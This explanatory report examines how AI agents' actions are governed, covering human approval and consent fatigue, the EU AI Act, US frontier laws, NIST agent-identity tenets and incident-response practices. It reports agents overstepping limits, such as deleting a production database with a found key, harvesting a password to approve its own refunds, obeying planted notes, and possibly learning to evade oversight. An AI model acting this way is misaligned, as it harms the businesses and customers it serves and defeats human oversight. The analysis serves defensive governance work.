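A log can still prevent loss if the action can be undone and someone reads the log in time. Nobody at PocketOS could have responded to an alert in nine seconds, but if Railway's 48-hour delay had already been in place, an employee who read the log the next morning could have restored the disk.

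The Morphisec executive suggests that security teams report how many agent actions they blocked or sent for approval in a quarter. A survey could ask for the same count, which would be harder to inflate than "maturity". But a count of zero could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the gate was never connected. A shop can check the gate by having a test account propose a forbidden refund and seeing whether any money moves.

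### Asking a person first

When a gateway holds a $240 refund for approval, a clerk sees the order, the amount and the reason. The log records who decided, so the clerk can't later deny authorising the payment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that this accountability can be hollow. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described the risk of "consent fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST compares it to an attack on two-step logins in which an attacker who already has the password floods the victim's phone with login requests until the victim approves one.

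The comparison is useful but imperfect, because an unexpected login request gives people a reason to be suspicious, while an agent's requests mostly concern work the user asked for. Approving an agent's requests is nearly always right, so users may fall into the habit of approving even more easily. NIST argues by analogy here and gives no figures for how often people approve requests or how long they spend reading them.

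A company's own records could supply some of those figures, but an approval rate alone isn't enough, because a clerk who approves 99% of requests may be careless or may be working with a good agent. The shop could mix in a few harmless test requests that a careful reader would reject, such as a refund larger than the price of the order, and count how many the clerk approves. It could also record how long the clerk takes to approve each request after opening it, since nobody can check a customer's refund history in two seconds.

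NIST also points to the risk that an agent could ask a person for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets agents request more information in the middle of a task. The MCP specification warns against this use. An agent that got the clerk's login this way could approve its own refunds.

### One company's approvals for a day

Suppose a company has 37 agents, the mean Gravitee reported, and each proposes 40 actions a day that would have an outside effect, such as making a payment, sending an email or changing a customer record. If a careful check takes 90 seconds, checking all 1,480 requests takes 37 hours. That would need seven reviewers if each can keep up careful checking for six hours a day. A single reviewer would have under 15 seconds for each request.

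The comparison assumes that three of the day's requests would do harm, that a careful check catches 90% of harmful requests, and that a 15-second glance catches 30%. The third option below sends only the riskiest 2% of requests to a person and assumes that half of the harmful ones are among them. These rates are invented for the example.

| Arrangement | Requests read | Reading time per day | Harmful requests caught, of 3 |
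|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewers check everything | 1,480 | 37 hours | 2.7 |
| One reviewer glances at everything | 1,480 | 6 hours | 0.9 |
| One reviewer checks the riskiest 2% | 30 | 45 minutes | 1.35 |

On these assumptions, one person who reads 30 requests properly catches more than one who skims them all. More generally, if *s* is the share of harmful requests that the selection rule sends to a person, selective review wins when

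*s* × 0.9 > 0.3

so the rule has to find more than a third of the harm. A rule based only on the size of each payment could miss that mark, because it would never select the five $90 refunds.

The 90% figure for the seven reviewers is probably optimistic. Only about one request in 490 would be harmful, so each reviewer would see a harmful one roughly every two or three days, after correctly approving hundreds of others. With selective review, one request in 20 would be harmful, which gives the reviewer much more reason to keep reading.

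The number of approvals also grows with the number of agents. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous within four years, under human oversight. If each agent still needed 40 approvals a day, the people overseeing them would have little time for other work.

### Rare approvals, or approval of a plan

Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a blog post by a compliance firm, recommends keeping human approval for rare, high-impact steps. If someone must approve every tool call, it argues, the company has "a pop-up farm" and no control. The post offers no evidence for this, but the arithmetic above and the incidents support its recommendation. On 24 April, Crane would have needed to decide only whether to delete a production disk. An action that can't be undone also justifies a check longer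 than 90 seconds.

Actions that no person reviews still need limits in code. In the example, 1,450 requests a day go ahead unread, and the company depends on permissions, caps on total spending and reversibility to keep the damage from the 1.5 harmful ones small.

Another proposal is to have a person approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions that AI developers are working on approved "flight plans", which could reduce consent fatigue and keep sensitive information out of the prompt. For the torn coat, the plan might be to read one order, refund up to $240 to the card used to pay for it, and send one confirmation email. The clerk would see the refund and the email together and make one decision. If a typical task has three such actions, the company's 1,480 requests would fall to about 490, although each would take longer to read.

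The approval binds the agent only if an enforcement point compares every call with the plan and sends any call that departs from it back to the clerk. Sapien's generated policies already work like this. But an agent often can't know its later steps until it has seen the results of earlier ones. A reader commenting under NIST's post similarly pointed out that people grant authorisation at one moment, while the agent may later switch tools, delegate or find another path. If the order turns out to contain two damaged coats, the agent has to come back for a second approval. The clerk could avoid that by approving a looser plan, such as "resolve today's complaints", but that plan would permit almost any refund.

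## What laws and official guidance require of models and of actions

A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds has to follow several sets of rules, and legislators wrote most of them without agents in mind. Some rules apply to the model, some to the system that a company builds on it, and some to the organisation that trains or runs the system. Others apply to an effect, often regardless of what caused it.

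| What the rule binds | Main rules | Who has to comply | What follows for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | EU duties for general-purpose models; California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers | The model's developer | The shop may get documentation about the model, but no rule about refunds |
| The system built on the model | EU duties for high-risk systems; an EU duty to disclose that a system is an AI | The company that supplies the system | Customers must learn that they are dealing with an AI; the high-risk duties don't apply |
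| The organisation that trains or runs the system | EU duties for deployers of high-risk systems; voluntary US guidance on agents | The developer or the shop | Good advice, mostly not binding |
| The effect | Data protection, payment, computer misuse and liability law | Usually the shop | Applies to every refund and email |

### Why an agent counts as a system in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of this definition. The wording on autonomy covers both agents that request approval before each step and agents that never do, and a payment made by an agent influences something outside the system.

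A model alone doesn't meet the definition. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For the refund agent, those components include the harness, the tools and the payment key.

The Act then gives different duties to the companies involved:

- The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.
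- The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, build in logging and human oversight, make it accurate, robust and secure, and assess all of this before putting it on the market.
- The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a high-risk system, has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

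A company that develops a model and also sells an agent built on it, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, is both a model provider and a system provider.

The model duties take some account of what agents can do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a voluntary code of practice advises model providers on systemic risks from agents. The code also calls for extensive measures against misuse, which the paper finds the Act itself covers fairly thinly. However, none of these provisions requires anyone to hold an individual action, such as a $240 refund.

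### The use decides whether an agent is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Nannini and colleagues used this test to sort common agents into nine categories. They classify a recruitment agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but not a customer service agent that pays refunds, unless it is used in credit or insurance decisions. Both agents could run on the same model and harness.

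An agent's permissions therefore don't determine its category. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can delete a production database, so the Act's strictest duties probably wouldn't have applied to the agent that erased PocketOS's data. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The list is useful even for an agent that isn't high-risk, because it also shows which other laws apply.

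A customer can also change an agent's category. If the shop buys a general office agent and sets it to rank job applicants, that new purpose is high-risk, and the Act treats the shop as the provider. A company with no AI engineers could therefore have to meet all of a provider's duties.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that summer. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Compliance guides written before the change may still give August 2026.

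### Logging, human oversight and robustness

Both papers argue that the Act fits agents badly. Nannini and colleagues, who write for companies that have to comply, think the Act can cover agents if providers meet some demanding technical conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear.

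Suppose the shop has an agent that ranks job applicants, books interviews and sends rejection emails. The agent is high-risk, so the articles on logging, oversight and robustness would apply from December 2027.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system poses a risk or has undergone a *substantial modification*. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

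An agent's behaviour can change without anyone releasing a new version. The recruitment agent might build up notes on past applicants, connect to a new tool, or run on a model that its vendor has updated. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Article 12 supports this conclusion, because a company can't identify a substantial modification if it can't tell when the behaviour changed.

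Many agents could still comply under that conclusion. A provider could make most changes traceable by saving the model version, instructions, tool list and agent memory for each run. The Act also permits changes in a system that keeps learning, if the provider set them out in advance and assessed them.

Article 12 doesn't say that an agent's log must include each tool call, or calls that a gateway blocked. A provider could record only the final rankings and argue that this is enough, but an investigator would then struggle to find out why an applicant was rejected.

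**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. People must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so the article doesn't require a person to approve every step.

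Gardhouse and colleagues consider these provisions ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. The stop requirement seems to fit agents well, though it is demanding. In Khan's tests, each of the six frameworks had at least one kind of tool that could still act after a cancellation, so a provider that relied on the framework's cancel function might not comply.

The requirement about reversing outputs fits less well, because a recruiter can override a ranking before acting on it, but nobody can reverse a rejection email that an applicant has read. The provider could solve this by holding emails until a recruiter approves them. The article's wording implies such a control without describing it. The criticism is therefore strongest for an agent that sends emails on its own and much weaker for one that needs a recruiter's approval first.

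Nannini and colleagues add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. That is a reason to put the stop mechanism outside the model. Article 14 also expects the people overseeing a system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, but awareness alone does little to counter approval fatigue.

**Robustness.** Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money over the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

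They use the case to argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness, which the Act requires, are poor measures of an agent's performance. This is convincing for accuracy, since a month of shopkeeping has no single correct answer. Robustness is a better measure, as they acknowledge. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, which fairly describes staff talking a shopkeeper into discounts. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans. But it doesn't specify how much resilience is enough, or how to measure it over hundreds of connected steps.

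The vending machine would not count as high-risk, so Article 15 of the EU AI Act would not apply to it. A rule in the till that blocked sales below cost would have prevented some of the losses, whichever model was running the shop.

Article 15 also covers security, including inputs designed to make a model err, and that wording is broad enough to include prompt injection. According to Nannini and colleagues, any technical standard implementing the article for agents with tools must address privileges in the system's architecture. They list minimising privileges outside the generative model among the main compliance problems for agents.

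The article itself doesn't mention privileges. The evidence from enforcement tests favours Nannini and colleagues, because even if a model resists most attacks, another control has to stop the rest. A provider could still argue, with some truth, that training the model to resist injection is also a security measure.

Their claim about standards is a forecast. Most of the drafts were confidential when they wrote, so they inferred from the Act what a standard would need to contain. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A standard that specified enforcing permissions outside the model would therefore be the closest the EU has come to requiring action governance, even though companies could still choose another method.

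### When several companies share an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands" problem, in which several companies each control part of an agent and none sees all of it. The Act deals with this mainly through disclosure, with the model's provider informing the system's provider, which then informs the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for each company to find out what the others know, and that disclosure doesn't adequately fix the problem.

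The PocketOS deletion shows how responsibility can be divided among several companies. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the harness, PocketOS used the agent, and Railway carried out the deletion. The simplest fix was for Railway to delay deletions, but a hosting company isn't a provider or deployer of the agent under the Act. The Act also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of tools and services integrated into it, but that rule wouldn't have covered a coding agent, or a hosting service that the agent reached with a key it had found in a file.

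National authorities generally supervise AI systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division and could delay a response. If the recruitment agent started sending wrong rejections after a model update, both authorities would need information, and neither would see the agent's actions as they happened. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments have enough staff and technical skill.

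The AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents by early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. Companies therefore had to work out for themselves how most of these articles apply.

### American state laws on frontier developers

In the United States, the main binding rules of this kind come from the states and apply to companies that develop the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

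These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers.

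California's law covers what a model might do as well as what it might write. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. But the harm has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deleting a company's database would fall far short of that threshold. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not count as a critical safety incident, since the provision on loss of control requires death or bodily injury.

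Federal guidance covers much more of what happens between a tool call and its effect than the frontier laws do, but it is voluntary. A US company that connects a purchased model to its payment system therefore has detailed federal advice available but no duty under those laws.

### NIST's tenets for agent identity

An executive order of September 2026 requires federal executive agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, except in statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is therefore an AI agent, and the term does not imply that it is more intelligent than a person.

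NIST's project on agent identity began with a concept paper in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the paper focused on systems that choose tools and take actions. It excluded systems that consist only of a language model and systems that look up documents to help a model answer. This boundary is close to the one between producing text and causing effects.

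The paper drew more than 600 responses. In an August post, NIST argued that an agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The post also described security problems that "model-only" guardrails cannot yet fully solve, as quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*.

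On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), with co-authors from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they ask of a system:

- Each agent has an identity of its own, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
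- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what the agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A record of the agent's actions reveals any tampering, and the agent cannot alter it.

The basic idea of action governance is to separate permission from decision. NIST also wants access decisions to be deterministic, and a second language model judging each request would not meet that standard by itself.

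Under the tenets, the refund agent would have its own account instead of a clerk's login, a credential that expires after the approved payment, and a log on a machine it can't write to. The long-lived, account-wide key at PocketOS met almost none of these requirements.

Biometric Update also reports that NIST believes the tenets have to work together. To stop a confused deputy, a system needs proper delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic decisions. Giving the refund agent its own account would not be enough if that account could refund any customer's order.

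NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient". It cites no experiment for this, but the results on refusals and tool calls are consistent with it. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The next steps are demonstrations in companies and for consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples.

However, confirming an agent's identity doesn't confirm its user's intention, because an agent with a valid login can still ask for something the user never wanted. The technology chief of iProov, which sells identity checks, raised this problem at an industry conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The tenet about involving people when the stakes are high helps only if those people can see what they are approving.

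### Control incidents, and why prompt injection is left out

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that act outside their instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

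The first practice contains ten technical measures. Only one, clear instructions about the scope of the task, works through the model. The others include least privilege, restricted communication between agents, a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, a monitored gateway for any network access the agent needs, and a way to stop an agent quickly. Developers should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

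The document introduces the term *SI control incident* for an event in which one or more agents took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

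A footnote says that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it, and so is not the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden behaviour. Applied to familiar cases, the definition gives results like these:

| Event | Who directed the action | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
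| The agent at PocketOS deletes the production database | Nobody | Control incident |
| The refund agent misreads the $100 rule and pays $240 | Nobody | Control incident only if the payment counts as "significant" |
| The refund agent pays $240 because of a planted note | An attacker | Not a control incident; possibly a cybersecurity incident |
| The refund agent tries to use a stolen key and a gateway blocks it, with no attacker involved | Nobody | Near-miss |

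Counting attacks separately from spontaneous behaviour helps a developer who wants to know whether the model itself tends to exceed its task, because a rise in a combined count could come from either. The two can be hard to tell apart, though. To classify a refund, for example, an investigator has to know everything the agent read before issuing it, so the logs must include tool results as well as tool calls.

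The categories can also overlap. A planted note might lead an agent to open one file, and the agent might then take another key and reach a second system without anyone directing it to. The words "primary cause" seem to allow the later actions to count as a control incident.

In a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a security company's co-founder, objected that the definition omits prompt injection and that the monitoring advice omits identities and access tokens. Parnes has a commercial interest in that advice, but the point about tokens is good. The monitoring practices list the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. Monitoring all four could still miss a stolen token used from another machine, even though other practices in the document call for managing and revoking credentials.

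The objection about injection is weaker, because the document's technical limits, such as a network list that blocks unknown servers, work whether an attacker or the model chose the action. NIST is also planning other guidance for attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident guide into one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Until that guidance is out, a company that tracks only control incidents would miss many of the attacks in the AgentDojo tests.

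The later practices cover what to do after an incident, and a law firm's summary in the National Law Review lists the main steps. The organisation should automatically stop the affected agent, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials the agent accessed. It should preserve evidence, including actions and tool calls it rejected. Before restarting, it should check that its stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's steps. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect.

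Replaying the incident is practical for an ordinary company too. After a wrongful refund, the shop could send the same sequence of calls to a test copy of its gateway and see whether the new rule stops it. Keeping the evidence can create privacy problems, since rejected calls can contain personal data. The law firm advises companies to reconcile these records with their privacy and data retention rules before an incident happens.

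The firm also expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable AI design, even though they are voluntary. This prediction is plausible because a court in a negligence case may ask what precautions a careful company would have taken, and a lawyer could point to government advice about gateways and least privilege. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work.

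### Laws that already reach the effect

Older and broader laws already apply to what an agent does. Suppose the refund agent emails one customer's name and home address to another customer in the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this is a personal data breach if it results from a security failure. The shop must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

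The shop has the same duty whether the cause is a planted note, a badly trained model, a programming error or a tired clerk, because the shop decides why and how it uses its customers' data. It can't avoid the duty by showing that the model passed its safety tests, although good precautions may reduce a fine. The same email would be a control incident under the US practices only if nobody had directed the agent to send it.

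Payment law also applies to purchases by agents, but less clearly. A payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update says that protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A person who gave an agent the card for shopping may therefore find it hard to argue that a bad purchase was unauthorised. The law of delegation could help decide such cases, but it developed around human representatives.

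Computer misuse law depends on a person's state of mind. The main US statute covers intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and the UK offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. If a company tells its agent to break into a competitor's system, these laws apply in the usual way. If the agent breaks in without anyone intending it, prosecutors may struggle to show that a person committed the crime. The victim could still sue the company for carelessness.

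The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defective agent can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes. It would cover the loss of family photographs from a customer's laptop, but a company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law.
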